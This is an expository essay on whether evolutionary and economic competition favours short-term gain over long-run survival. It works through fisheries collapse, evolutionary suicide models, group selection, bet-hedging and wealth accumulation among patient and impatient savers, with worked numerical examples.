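# Short-term advantage versus long-run outcomes in evolutionary and technological competition

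## The claim that competition rewards the short term

Competition spreads whatever works best under present conditions, such as traits that help an animal leave the most young or practices that help a firm earn the most. These traits and practices may later cause harm, sometimes only to the winner and sometimes to everyone around it. Biologists, economists and technology writers disagree about how often this happens and whether competition eventually undoes the harm.

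When several fishing fleets share a sea, one may buy bigger nets, fish through the spawning season and land twice the catch of its rivals. It spends the profit on more boats, and the rivals either copy it or sell up. For some years it is the most successful fleet on the coast, but then the fish run out for everyone. Something close to this happened on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, where overfishing destroyed the cod stock and ruined the local industry. The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn uses the case in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* to show how sensible choices add up to a bad result. The cod are a common resource, which many users draw on and none can easily keep others from using. A fleet that respects its quota while the others overfish gives up part of its catch and still loses the fish later. Overfishing is therefore more profitable for each fleet whatever the others do, though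 all would be better off if all held back. Economists call this an inefficient Nash equilibrium, a state in which everyone is worse off than they could be but nobody gains by changing course alone. This reasoning applies only when many fleets share the sea, because a single owner would bear the whole loss of next year's fish.

The claim that competition rewards the short term has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, selection always favours the current winner, whatever the later consequences. In the weak form, it does so under identifiable conditions, such as when many fleets fish the same sea without an enforceable quota. The strong form, if true, would let us predict the outcome in any competitive field without studying it, but one good class of counter-examples is enough to refute it. The weak form survives counter-examples, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies the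 conditions and checks whether they hold.

### Selection as a filter

The standard statement of natural selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, has three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' success. Philosophers have found populations that evolve without meeting these conditions. In one example, two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one spreads because it breeds twice as fast.

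In "Good Design", a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins calls natural selection blind because it "does not see ahead, does not plan consequences". A trait spreads because its bearers have already left more copies of it, and any harm it will cause twenty generations later has not yet affected that number. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), Rönn gives the example of a predator that becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey and starves.

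The strong claim does not follow from selection's lack of foresight. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that groups whose genes lead them to wipe themselves out do eventually disappear, so selection still removes traits that fail late. Rönn replied that this works only while some groups survive; if one failure kills them all, nothing is left to select. Both points seem right. The lack of foresight explains why nothing stops a ruinous trait from beginning to spread, but whether the trait lasts depends on whether any line without it is still alive when the harm occurs.

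Selection of this kind does not require genes. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists could drop the assumption that firms foresee and maximise their profits, because the economy selects the firms that happen to fit. In his words, quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), "those who realize positive profits are the survivors", whether the profits came from reasoning or luck. Here imitation plays the role of heredity, and innovation plays the role of mutation.

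Firms can also win by growing, even if no rival fails. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, Rönn and his host describe investors moving money towards the highest returns and boards replacing chief executives who fall behind. Technologies and business methods spread mostly by copying. Once one social media platform held its users with endless scrolling, others added it. States also copy one another's laws, such as those that treat a corporation as a person. Selection of states by survival is weaker, at least at present. A reader commenting on *Long Views Are Competitive*, by the economist Robin Hanson, cites Lebanon as a state that governs badly but persists because the great powers uphold a norm against conquest.

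Imitation probably makes competition favor short-term gains more, since rivals can copy a method long before its harms appear. But it also has the opposite effect, because people can study past failures, such as the collapse of the Grand Banks cod fishery, before choosing what to copy.

### Fitness, relative growth and absolute growth

Fitness is the rate at which a type reproduces, or at which others copy it, in given conditions. Much of the dispute depends on whether this means relative growth, which compares a type with its rivals, or absolute growth, which is the rise or fall in its own numbers. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) works through what it could mean for a new type to be "70% fitter" than its ancestor. The table starts with a million of each type. The first three rows are Kokko's, and the last extends her arithmetic to a declining population.

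| What happens | Older type at the end | Newer type at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,400,000 |
| The older type holds steady | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 2,700,000 |
| The total stays fixed | 740,740 | 1,259,260 | 2,000,000 |
| Both shrink | 500,000 | 850,000 | 1,350,000 |

In every row, the newer type ends up 1.7 times as numerous as the older one, and its share rises from 50% to 63%. The shares are therefore the same whether total numbers grow or collapse.

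The difference appears in real organisms. In an experiment that has followed the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* for more than 70,000 generations, the evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two grow in one flask. But Kokko notes that when the two grow separately, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor did, partly because each cell is larger.

She explains how the two measures come apart by splitting the change in a population's fitness into a pair of terms:

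change = (new type in old surroundings − old type in old surroundings) + (new type in new surroundings − new type in old surroundings)

Selection makes the first bracket positive, because the new type had to beat the old one to spread. The second bracket measures how that spread affects the surroundings, including rivals, and is usually negative. For example, each tree that grows taller shades its neighbours, so all of them must put energy into trunks. The resulting forest catches no more light than a low mat of plants would, and it turns sunlight into seed more slowly. Kokko concludes that wherever a type can gain by exploiting its own kind, relative advantage takes precedence over the fitness of the population.

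Which type counts as fitter can also depend on whether offspring are counted per lifetime or per unit of time. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, consider individuals that give birth at rate *b* and die at rate *d*. Each individual leaves *b*/*d* offspring on average over its lifetime, and its lineage grows at rate *b* − *d*. With *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, that is two offspring and a growth rate of 0.1. If both rates double, each individual still leaves two offspring, but the lineage grows at 0.2. After a disaster has thinned the population, selection favours the faster type.

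### Who bears the later cost

A later cost can fall on the winner alone, on everyone in the competition, or on outsiders. Arguments about short-termism often run these together, and they predict different things. A standard equation in population genetics shows why. If a type makes up a proportion *p* of the population, its proportion in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *w̄*

where *w* is the type's own fitness and *w̄* the average fitness of the population.

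Suppose the greedy fleet's fishing halves every fleet's catch. Then *w* and *w̄* both halve, the fraction stays the same, and the greedy fleet keeps gaining share of a declining fishery. Harm that falls equally on all competitors doesn't change their relative success. The decline should therefore continue with no correction from within, unless a separate population has avoided the trait. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady et al., 2019) describes the biological version, in which selection favours individuals that consume more and the environment degrades even though their numbers have not risen. In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, selection among individuals favours an adaptation that drives the whole population extinct.

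When the harm falls only on the winner, it lowers *w* directly and selection can act on it, though perhaps late. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on selection and agency, gives a toy model. A tribe may live in the Gardens, where it multiplies tenfold in 99 generations out of 100 and dies out in the other, or on the Heath, where it always multiplies by 1.1. The Gardens have the higher expected growth per generation, 9.9 against 1.1. But growth compounds, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. A Garden tribe has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. The short-term type should therefore lead for a while and then die out, leaving only the cautious type.

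That prediction depends on the Heath tribe surviving until a plague comes. If both tribes drew on the same limited food, the ratio of Heath-dwellers to their rivals would fall about ninefold each generation. After ten generations they would be fewer than one in a billion, and there is a 90% chance that no plague would have come by then, so they would need somewhere to live without competing with their rivals. *Lineage Selection and the Maintenance of Sex* describes the same difficulty in biology: a single asexual female's descendants could replace a sexual population of a million in about 20 generations, so if asexual lines die out sooner than sexual ones, the sexual survivors must come from other populations or species.

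Harm to outsiders does not reduce a competitor's success. Rönn's book opens with Picher, Oklahoma, a mining town that boomed in the early twentieth century while toxic waste piled up beside the houses. Children played on the heaps, people fell ill and died, and the authorities eventually closed the town. The mine owners' accounts did not include the residents' health, and a mine that had paid for safe disposal would have earned less than its rivals. The winner's advantage need not be short-term. Greenberg made this point about predators, which harm their prey and may prosper for as long as some prey remain. Competition gives no reason to expect such harm to stop, early or late, so someone outside it has to change the rules.

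### Rönn's Darwinian traps

Rönn's *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) is a recent and sweeping statement of the strong view. Rönn founded a carbon-accounting company after working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks. His central term is the "Darwinian demon", a selection pressure towards short-sighted behaviour that does widespread harm over time. (Biologists already used the phrase for an imaginary organism that breeds from birth, without limit, and never dies.) Others call the same pattern a multipolar trap or a tragedy of the commons, but Rönn wanted a name that pointed to its evolutionary origin.

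Rönn argues that selection works on anything that varies, succeeds unequally and gets passed on, including companies and countries, and that it rewards immediate survival. When resources are finite, those in a mixed population who take more do better, and those who hold back either dwindle or start taking more too. Societies that exploit nature ruthlessly grow stronger than those that do not, and their competition over resources leads to an arms race, from stone axes to nuclear bombs. A state cannot simply opt out of that race. Rönn expects the race to build advanced AI to follow the same course.

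Rönn's examples include cancer, tax havens, accounting fraud, grade inflation and beauty filters on social media. Not all of these support the claim that competition rewards the short term. Cancer kills the body it depends on, but a tax haven may thrive indefinitely at its neighbours' expense. In the interview, Rönn defined a demon as a pressure to act in ways that are bad for others, which does not mention time. When Greenberg objected that harm to others is not the same as short-termism, Rönn agreed. A reader of his summary also objected that selection explains the body's defences against cancer and why viruses do not usually kill their hosts.

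Rönn's response to the evidence of cooperation is less absolute than his slogans. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, he grants that selection also produces "Darwinian angels", pressures towards cooperation that built cells out of molecules and societies out of individuals, but he doubts that they can be relied on. His thought experiment has ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, in which a gene for ruinous consumption keeps arising. If each room has a one-in-six chance of ruin per generation (the reading that fits his figures), about one room is still alive after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would see an unbroken history and conclude that life is robust.

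The thought experiment weakens life's long survival as evidence that life is safe. But it gives no reason to think life is fragile, since the inhabitants of a truly safe room would see the same history. Rönn himself names diversity as one of the strongest arguments against fragility, because when life takes enough forms, no single ruinous mutant can easily kill them all.

The opposing view is that long competition favours the patient because, as Hanson argues, a firm can survive a slight disadvantage for a year but probably not for decades.

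### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model's results follow from its assumptions and depend heavily on what the modeller leaves out. Smith and colleagues explain that modellers usually assign short-term rates of survival and reproduction, then derive the long-term outcome. Many standard models, however, assign only relative fitness and fix the population's size separately, so they cannot show a population shrinking because its members do badly, as when a fishery collapses.

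Selection can favour evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new variation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, reports that Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to switch back and forth between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates very easily, which lets its descendants adapt again and again. The experimenters imposed this regular alternation, so the result does not show how often it occurs in nature.

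Observational studies can cover scales that no laboratory can reach, but they cannot control conditions. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists traits that may help individuals while raising their species' risk of extinction, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants. Large mammals also differ from small ones in many other ways, so it is hard to tell which difference raises the risk. Observation may also miss the worst failures, as Rönn's sealed rooms illustrate, because they leave no one to record them.

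A finding about bacteria applies to fishing fleets only to the extent that copying, inheritance and the delay before the harm appears work alike in both. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, so having some form of variation, copying and selection is not enough to predict how closely it will behave like biological evolution. Fleet owners, for example, can read a stock survey and agree to a quota, which bacteria cannot do.

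## Mathematical models of natural selection

A greedy fishing fleet can increase its share of the catch in a shrinking fishery because the damage it does harms all fleets equally. A few lines of algebra can describe this process from the first greedy individual to the collapse, and changing the assumptions one at a time shows what would stop it.

### A shared resource, step by step

Suppose that restrained and greedy types feed on one common resource, and that a fraction *p* of the population is greedy. In each generation, restrained individuals multiply by

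1.2 − 0.4*p*

A wholly restrained population therefore grows by 20% a generation. Greedy individuals deplete the resource, so the restrained growth factor falls from 1.2 towards 0.8 as the greedy share, *p*, approaches 1. Greedy individuals use the same resource but take slightly more of it, so their growth factor is always 1.1 times the restrained one. The ratio of greedy to restrained individuals thus rises by 10% a generation, whatever the state of the resource.

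If greedy individuals start as 1% of the population, their ratio to the other type is 1 to 99. That ratio must grow 99-fold before the two types are equal, which takes about 48 generations. Each generation, the total population is multiplied by (1.2 − 0.4*p*)(1 + 0.1*p*), the average over both types. This average falls below 1, and the population shrinks, once *p* passes about 0.65. The table shows a population that starts with 1,000 individuals.

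| Generation | Greedy share | Growth factor of the total | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.20 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 6% | 1.18 | 34,000 |
| 40 | 31% | 1.11 | 600,000 |
| 48 | 49% | 1.05 | 1,100,000 |
| 55 | 66% | 1.00 | 1,400,000 |
| 80 | 95% | 0.90 | 270,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.88 | 25,000 |

The total population grows for the first 55 generations, though its slowing growth is a sign of the coming decline. The number of restrained individuals begins to fall around generation 48, while the number of greedy ones keeps rising for another ten generations. The population is extinct by about generation 180. Reverting to restraint does not help an individual at any stage. Even in the ruined population, a restrained mutant multiplies by 0.8 each generation, while its greedy neighbours multiply by 0.88.

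The example makes extinction too easy because the damage to the pasture depends on the proportion of greedy individuals, not their number, so 25,000 of them keep it as bare as a million did. On a real pasture, the grass would grow back as the grazers died off, and the population would probably settle at some lower number. A real population would die out only if something prevented that recovery.

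### The invasion test

Theorists seldom follow a population generation by generation. Adaptive dynamics, a branch of evolutionary theory, models a trait's evolution as a long series of small mutations. At each step, the theorist checks whether a few mutants could multiply in the environment created by the current population. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) defines a mutant's invasion fitness as its long-term exponential growth rate while it is rare. A resident population of steady size has a growth rate of zero, so a mutant with a positive rate can invade. If the mutation is small, the mutant usually replaces the residents, and the theorist repeats the test with the next mutation.

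In the worked example the residents are growing or shrinking, so the test is whether the mutant's growth rate exceeds theirs. A greedy mutant among restrained residents passes, multiplying by 1.32 against their 1.2, while a restrained mutant among greedy residents fails. The test reflects selection's lack of foresight because it compares growth only in the surroundings the old type made, not in those the new type will make.

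A lone mutant that passes the test may still die before it breeds. Smith and colleagues give the classic approximation that, in a steady population, a mutant with advantage *s* escapes early loss with probability 2*s*/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With a 10% advantage and a variance of 1, about one greedy mutant in five would establish itself. Chance therefore delays the spread of the greedy mutation, but if the mutation keeps recurring, one of the mutants will eventually establish itself.

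### How adaptation can end in extinction

Most species that ever lived are extinct, and the usual explanation is that their environment changed faster than they could adapt. *Evolutionary suicide* (Parvinen, 2005) reviews models in which a species' own adaptation can cause its extinction.

The earliest of these models, published by Matsuda and Abrams in 1994, concerns prey that become too timid. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, write it as

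d*n*/d*t* = *n* × [*B*(*c*) − *d* − δ*n* − *c*β*P*/(1 + *c*β*hn*)]

Here *n* is the density of prey and *c* is their foraging effort. Births, *B*(*c*), increase with foraging. The terms *d* + δ*n* cover deaths from crowding and other causes, and the last term covers deaths from *P* predators, which catch prey at rate β and need time *h* to handle each one.

This handling time creates the trap. A predator handling one animal is not hunting another, so each animal is safer when more active prey are around it. The fraction of predators still searching at prey density *n* is 1/(1 + *c*β*hn*). If *c*β*h* equals 1, half the predators are searching when prey density is 1, and a fifth are searching when it is 4.

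Now let foraging effort evolve. A slightly more timid mutant loses some births and avoids some attacks, and it invades whenever

*B*′(*c*) < β*P*/(1 + *c*β*hn*)

which means that the last bit of foraging adds more danger than offspring. As timid mutants spread, predators catch less, spend more of their time searching and make life more dangerous for every prey animal, so timidity may pay even better. Prey numbers fall, at first slowly. The equations have a stable population size and, below it, a threshold from which the prey cannot recover. As timidity increases, the two approach each other, meet and vanish, and the prey crash to extinction.

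Caution can therefore be as ruinous as greed. Each active animal kept predators occupied, which benefited the others but brought it no reward. In such a model, individuals gain a short-term advantage when they stop contributing to a shared benefit, whether by taking more or by hiding.

The result requires predators that can survive without this prey. If they eat nothing else, they starve as the prey decline, which eases the pressure on the prey. Matsuda and Abrams found no evolutionary suicide in that case. Vitale and Kisdi therefore gave the predators a second prey species. In one outcome, the first prey evolves in a way that lets the second enter the community. The second's arrival then makes it possible for the first to evolve to extinction, which a study of the first species alone would not predict.

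Parvinen and Dieckmann used two models to show that the winner under "optimizing" selection is not necessarily the last type to go extinct. Selection is optimizing when it maximises some fixed measure of fitness, which requires that the surroundings affect all types through a single quantity, such as the amount of food. The result is surprising because, in the food example, the winner is the type that can live on the least food, so it can survive where every rival would starve.

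In the first model, consumers harvest a resource that settles at a density of 1 if left alone and dies out below 0.125. A consumer that harvests more intensively always invades, because it gets more from the same amount of resource. As harvesting intensifies, the steady state gives way to cycles, which widen until, at an intensity of about 0.224, the resource falls below its threshold and both species die out. Just before this collapse, the resource density still averages about 0.5, four times the threshold, so a manager who watched only the average would miss the danger.

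Their second model needs only one species, with density *N* in one generation and

*s* × *N*² × e^(−*N*)

in the next. Growth is poor at low density, perhaps because mates are hard to find, and poor again under crowding. A type with a 10% higher *s* multiplies 10% faster in every generation whatever the density, exactly as the greedy type does in the worked example, so selection always raises *s*. At *s* = 15 the largest possible boom reaches a density of 8.1 and the crowding then cuts it to 0.29, well above the 0.07 needed for recovery. At *s* = 20 the boom reaches 10.8 and the next generation falls to 0.047, just under the 0.053 that it would now need. Parvinen and Dieckmann put the point of no return at about 19.6.

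These proofs show that selection can drive a species to extinction even while steadily improving something, but not how often this happens. Parvinen and Dieckmann concede that the fossil record rarely shows whether a species caused its own extinction or died out for another reason, and the clearest observed cases are collapses of bacterial populations in the laboratory.

### Why the tipping point must be sudden

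In all the extinctions described so far, a viable population passes a limit and crashes. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out when a population will evolve past such a limit. In a wide class of models, one requirement is a sudden transition to extinction.

If the population instead dwindled smoothly to nothing as its trait approached the limit, a new mutant near the limit would encounter few residents. But a mutant beyond the limit cannot sustain itself even with no residents present, so it could not invade, and evolution would stop before crossing the limit. A sudden tipping point removes this protection. The residents are still numerous at the limit and the resource is still adequate, so a mutant beyond the limit multiplies while it is rare and destroys the resource once it is common.

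Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception to the earlier proof. They modelled diseases such as sexually transmitted infections, in which each host has the same number of contacts however few hosts remain. A new strain's success then depends on the fraction of hosts that are healthy, which need not rise as hosts die out. That proof had assumed that a mutant's fitness is well defined in an empty population, but this fraction is undefined when there are no hosts. The pathogen can therefore keep evolving while host numbers decline gradually to zero, and it dies out with them. Even milder strains can cause this extinction. They keep infected hosts alive longer, which raises the proportion infected, and if infected hosts have few young, births may no longer replace deaths. The worked example falls under this exception because its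 damage also depends on a fraction.

How a population goes extinct affects how much warning there is. Parvinen and Dieckmann note that when a stable population size meets its extinction threshold, numbers usually decline first, which may prompt someone to act. When widening cycles threaten the population, the warning is the growing swings in its size.

Evolution can also save a population from extinction. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* describes how a population under stress may recover because its traits change as it declines. Whether evolution saves a population or drives it extinct depends on which traits selection favours when numbers are low, and no general theorem predicts the outcome.

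### Selection between groups

Everyone in the worked example shares one pasture, so everyone shares both the damage and the benefit of any restraint. For a population divided into groups, Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, models an individual's success as its gain over its neighbours multiplied by what the whole group produces. With only one group, that group output is the same for everyone and cancels out when individuals are compared.

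Fencing the pasture in two, with 100 restrained individuals on one side and 100 greedy ones on the other, reverses the result without changing how any individual behaves. Each generation, the restrained group's size is multiplied by 1.2 and the greedy group's by 0.88. After one generation there are 120 restrained individuals and 88 greedy ones, so the greedy share has fallen from 50% to 42%. After ten generations it is about 4%.

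Most real groups are mixed, and the Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, handles those. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives, the change in the average of any trait *z* is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

where *w* is fitness relative to the population's average. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and this is selection. The other term averages the differences between parents and offspring, which are zero here because greedy parents have greedy young. For a population in groups, the covariance splits again:

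selection = Cov(group's average fitness, group's average trait) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) inside each group

The table applies this to two groups of equal size, with half the total population greedy in every row. The middle columns are in percentage points.

| Greedy share in each group | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Overall greedy share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | −7.7 | 0 | 42.3% |
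| 20% and 80% | −2.8 | +1.5 | 48.8% |
| 40% and 60% | −0.3 | +2.3 | 52.0% |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | +2.4 | 52.4% |

When greedy individuals make up 20% of one group and 80% of the other, their share rises within both groups, to 21.6% and 81.5%, but falls overall because the less greedy group grows by 14% while the other shrinks by 5%. Their overall share would rise if the groups started closer together than about 26% and 74%. At that threshold, just under a quarter of the variation in greed is between the groups rather than within them.

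That condition is hard to meet. If new groups formed at random every generation, groups of four would just meet it and groups of five would not. Groups of relatives meet it much more easily, because a group founded by one parent's offspring is alike from the start. Biologists long argued over whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives or because it helps groups. Gardner explains that both accounts divide the same covariance in different ways. In the kin account, altruism is favoured when *br* > *c* (Hamilton's rule), where *b* is the benefit to a partner, *c* is the cost to the actor and *r* is their relatedness. The fraction of variation that lies between groups is one measure of relatedness.

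Critics have called Price's equation empty, comparing it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but defends it as a definition of selection. The critics have a point in this dispute. The equation shows that neither level of selection must win, but the figures in the table depend on the growth factors, and different growth factors would change the balance between the levels.

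The groups must also stay different. If the two mixed groups in the table stayed isolated, greedy individuals would take over each of them and both would shrink. A single greedy migrant into a restrained group of 100 starts the same 48-generation rise in the greedy share. Restraint lasts only if restrained groups send out settlers to found new groups before greedy individuals take over.

*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* shows how cooperation depends on population structure in soil microbes that release enzymes to break down organic matter. On one large, well-mixed site, selection always favours microbes that produce less enzyme, until the population dies out. In small populations, chance can occasionally favour those that produce more. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruists form colonies without imposed boundaries, and selection among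 the colonies offsets the altruists' losses within them.

### Good years and bad years

A type that gives up short-term growth can also win without competition between groups if conditions vary. For example, suppose a volatile type doubles in good years and falls to 0.4 of its numbers in bad ones, with the two equally likely. Its average growth factor is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, higher than that of a steady type that multiplies by 1.1 every year. But because growth compounds, one good year and one bad year leave the volatile type with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its starting numbers, while the steady type has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The volatile type's geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same result, is √0.8, or about 0.89, which means it shrinks by about 11% a year.

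The volatile type's average yearly growth factor of 1.2 is a poor guide to its typical outcome. Over 20 years its expected numbers grow 38-fold, because a few very lucky histories produce enormous populations. A typical history, with ten good years and ten bad, leaves about a tenth of the starting numbers, while the steady type grows almost sevenfold over the same period.

The steady type also takes time to pull ahead. The volatile type leads half the time after one year and about 17% of the time after ten years, and its chance of leading drops below 1% only after a century. An observer who arrived after a run of good years would mistake the volatile type for the winner.

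The best strategy is often a mixture. A type might place a sixth of its offspring where the volatile type lives and the rest where growth is a steady 1.1. It then multiplies by 1.25 in good years and 0.98 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of about 1.109, higher than either pure strategy. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Some plants do it by leaving part of their seed dormant each year. Stanford University's *Evolutionary theory of economic decisions* gives the example of a herding household that keeps drought-tolerant camels alongside its more productive goats.

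Small populations can die out by bad luck even when their geometric mean is high. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated individuals that inherit a probability of having fast-growing offspring, which multiply quickly in good conditions but die quickly in harsh ones. The other offspring grow slowly but endure harsh conditions. Mean growth peaked when about 80% of offspring were fast-growing, but extinction was least likely when almost none were. Large populations evolved towards the 80% mixture, while small ones evolved towards safer mixtures. This difference arose partly because the simulation replaced each extinct population with a new one and averaged over time, which gave more weight to populations that lasted longer.

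Smith and colleagues reach a similar result for seeds. In their model of a plant colonising empty ground, long-run growth is highest when about 80% of seeds germinate each year, but a newcomer's chance of lasting 20 generations is highest when far fewer germinate.

In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025), Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito held geometric mean fitness at 0.95, so that every population would eventually die out, and varied how much growth fluctuated. More volatile populations were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, because a declining population needs a run of good luck to last that long. Which strategy survives best therefore depends partly on the number of generations considered.

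### When each result holds

Greed takes over the shared pasture because its 10% advantage never shrinks. Suppose instead that the greedy multiplier is 1.1 − 0.2*p*, because greedy individuals interfere with one another more as they become more common. The advantage disappears at *p* = 0.5, where greed stops spreading and the shared growth factor is exactly 1. The population loses its 20% growth but survives. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) call such a partial loss a component tragedy and expect it to be very common. In a collapsing tragedy, by contrast, the resource is destroyed altogether. Policing can also limit greed. In many insect colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers lay, which removes most of the gain from cheating. But where punishing others reduces the punisher's own fitness, each individual does better by leaving the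 punishment to others, which recreates the original problem.

Even when selfish individuals have a lasting advantage, they drive a population extinct only if the damage they cause continues after their own numbers decline, as when a resource cannot regrow from low numbers or a predator has other food. Otherwise, the population persists but is smaller or poorer.

Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them when groups differ enough, restrained groups can use their higher output to form new groups, and few greedy migrants join them. A single well-mixed population meets none of these conditions.

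The geometric mean argument assumes that all members of a type have their good and bad years together. If the volatile type's members were spread out so that half had a good year while the other half had a bad one, the type would grow by a factor of 1.2 every year and outgrow the steady type, which grows by a factor of 1.1.

Bad years must also come often enough for restraint to win. Suppose the greedy multiply 10% faster per generation in ordinary times, but an occasional disaster kills nine in ten of them and spares the restrained. Restraint wins if disasters come more often than about once in 24 generations. If disasters are rarer but kill every greedy individual, restraint can still win, provided some restrained individuals, like the Heath tribe, have lasted until one comes.

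## Economic models of whether competition rewards patience

Patience does much better in economic models of saving than in the shared pasture, where whatever a restrained individual leaves uneaten goes to its neighbours. A household that spends less today keeps what it saves and earns a return on it. Some of these models predict that the most patient households end up with all the wealth.

### Ramsey's conjecture

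Economists measure patience by the discount factor, the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a benefit one period later. Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 values £100 next year at £99 now, and will wait if savings earn more than about 1%. Someone with a factor of 0.95 needs a return of about 5.3%.

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, conjectured that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital. In an example economy, machines and buildings are scarce at first and earn 8% a year, so everyone saves. As capital accumulates, the return falls because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Once the return drops below 5.3%, the impatient households start to spend their savings. The patient ones keep saving until it reaches about 1%, when they are content to hold what they have. By then the impatient households have sold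 their capital and live on wages.

This reasoning assumes that households live forever. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) assume instead that some owners die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are then richer on average, but they never own all the wealth. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add newcomers who arrive with no wealth. In their model, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from Ramsey's outcome to one in which less patient households also hold capital.

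### Two savers and a shared risk

When nothing interferes, a patient saver's wealth quickly rises relative to an impatient saver's. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption save a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount factor each period and spend the rest. If the patient saver has a discount factor of 0.99, the impatient saver has one of 0.95, and savings earn 3% a period, the patient saver's wealth grows by about 2% a period and the impatient saver's shrinks by about 2%. If savings earn 6%, both grow. In either case, the ratio of patient to impatient wealth is multiplied by 0.99/0.95 each period, an increase of about 4.2%.

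A patient saver who starts with 1% of the total, the same share the greedy type started with in the pasture, reaches half the total after ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.95), or about 111 periods.

Suppose the impatient saver runs the bank that holds both savers' deposits, so carelessly that each period it has a 3% chance of failing and ruining them both. The chance that it lasts 111 periods is 0.97¹¹¹, or about 3%. The table also shows a milder risk.

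| Patient saver's share | Periods needed | Chance of getting there, 3% risk of ruin | Chance of getting there, 0.5% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 | 17% | 75% |
| 50% | 111 | 3% | 57% |
| 90% | 165 | 0.7% | 44% |
| 99% | 223 | 0.1% | 33% |

If both savers know of the danger and save less because of it, they cut their saving in the same proportion, so the timetable doesn't change. If the danger shrinks along with the impatient saver's share of the wealth, the patient saver's chance of reaching half the wealth rises only to about 6%, because the impatient saver owns most of it for most of that time. If the bank held only its owner's money, its failure would make the patient saver win sooner.

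### Who survives in a complete market

Traders who save the same amount can still fare differently, because some predict events better than others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible outcome, such as one that pays £1 only if it rains tomorrow. They proved that a trader's long-run survival in such a market depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

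When each period's outcome is independent, like a coin toss, *The Market Organism* combines the two influences in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, *p* is the true probability of an outcome, and *q* is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum runs over all outcomes and measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are, and it is zero when they are correct. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes nothing.

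The proof relies on trade between people who disagree. Each trader gives up consumption in futures that seem unlikely to get more in futures that seem likely. The future that arrives is, on average, the one that accurate traders paid for. Four traders betting on a fair coin would have these scores:

| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |
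| 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| 0.99 | 65% | −0.057 |

In this model, a patient trader who believes a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads outlasts an impatient trader who knows the coin is fair, and market prices then come to reflect the mistaken 60%. If the patient trader believes the chance is 65%, they lose more wealth through this error than they gain through patience, and the impatient trader wins. Competition in the model rewards a combination of thrift and accuracy, so a very patient trader with poor forecasts can lose everything.

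In earlier work from 1992, summarised in their survey of market selection, Blume and Easley dropped the assumption that traders are rational and compared rules of behaviour directly. The winning rule gives a trader's share of wealth the highest expected logarithmic growth, or equivalently the highest geometric mean growth. A trader achieves this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing bets in proportion to the true probabilities. Someone who saves as much but bets differently for rational reasons can lose out to a person who follows the winning rule by accident.

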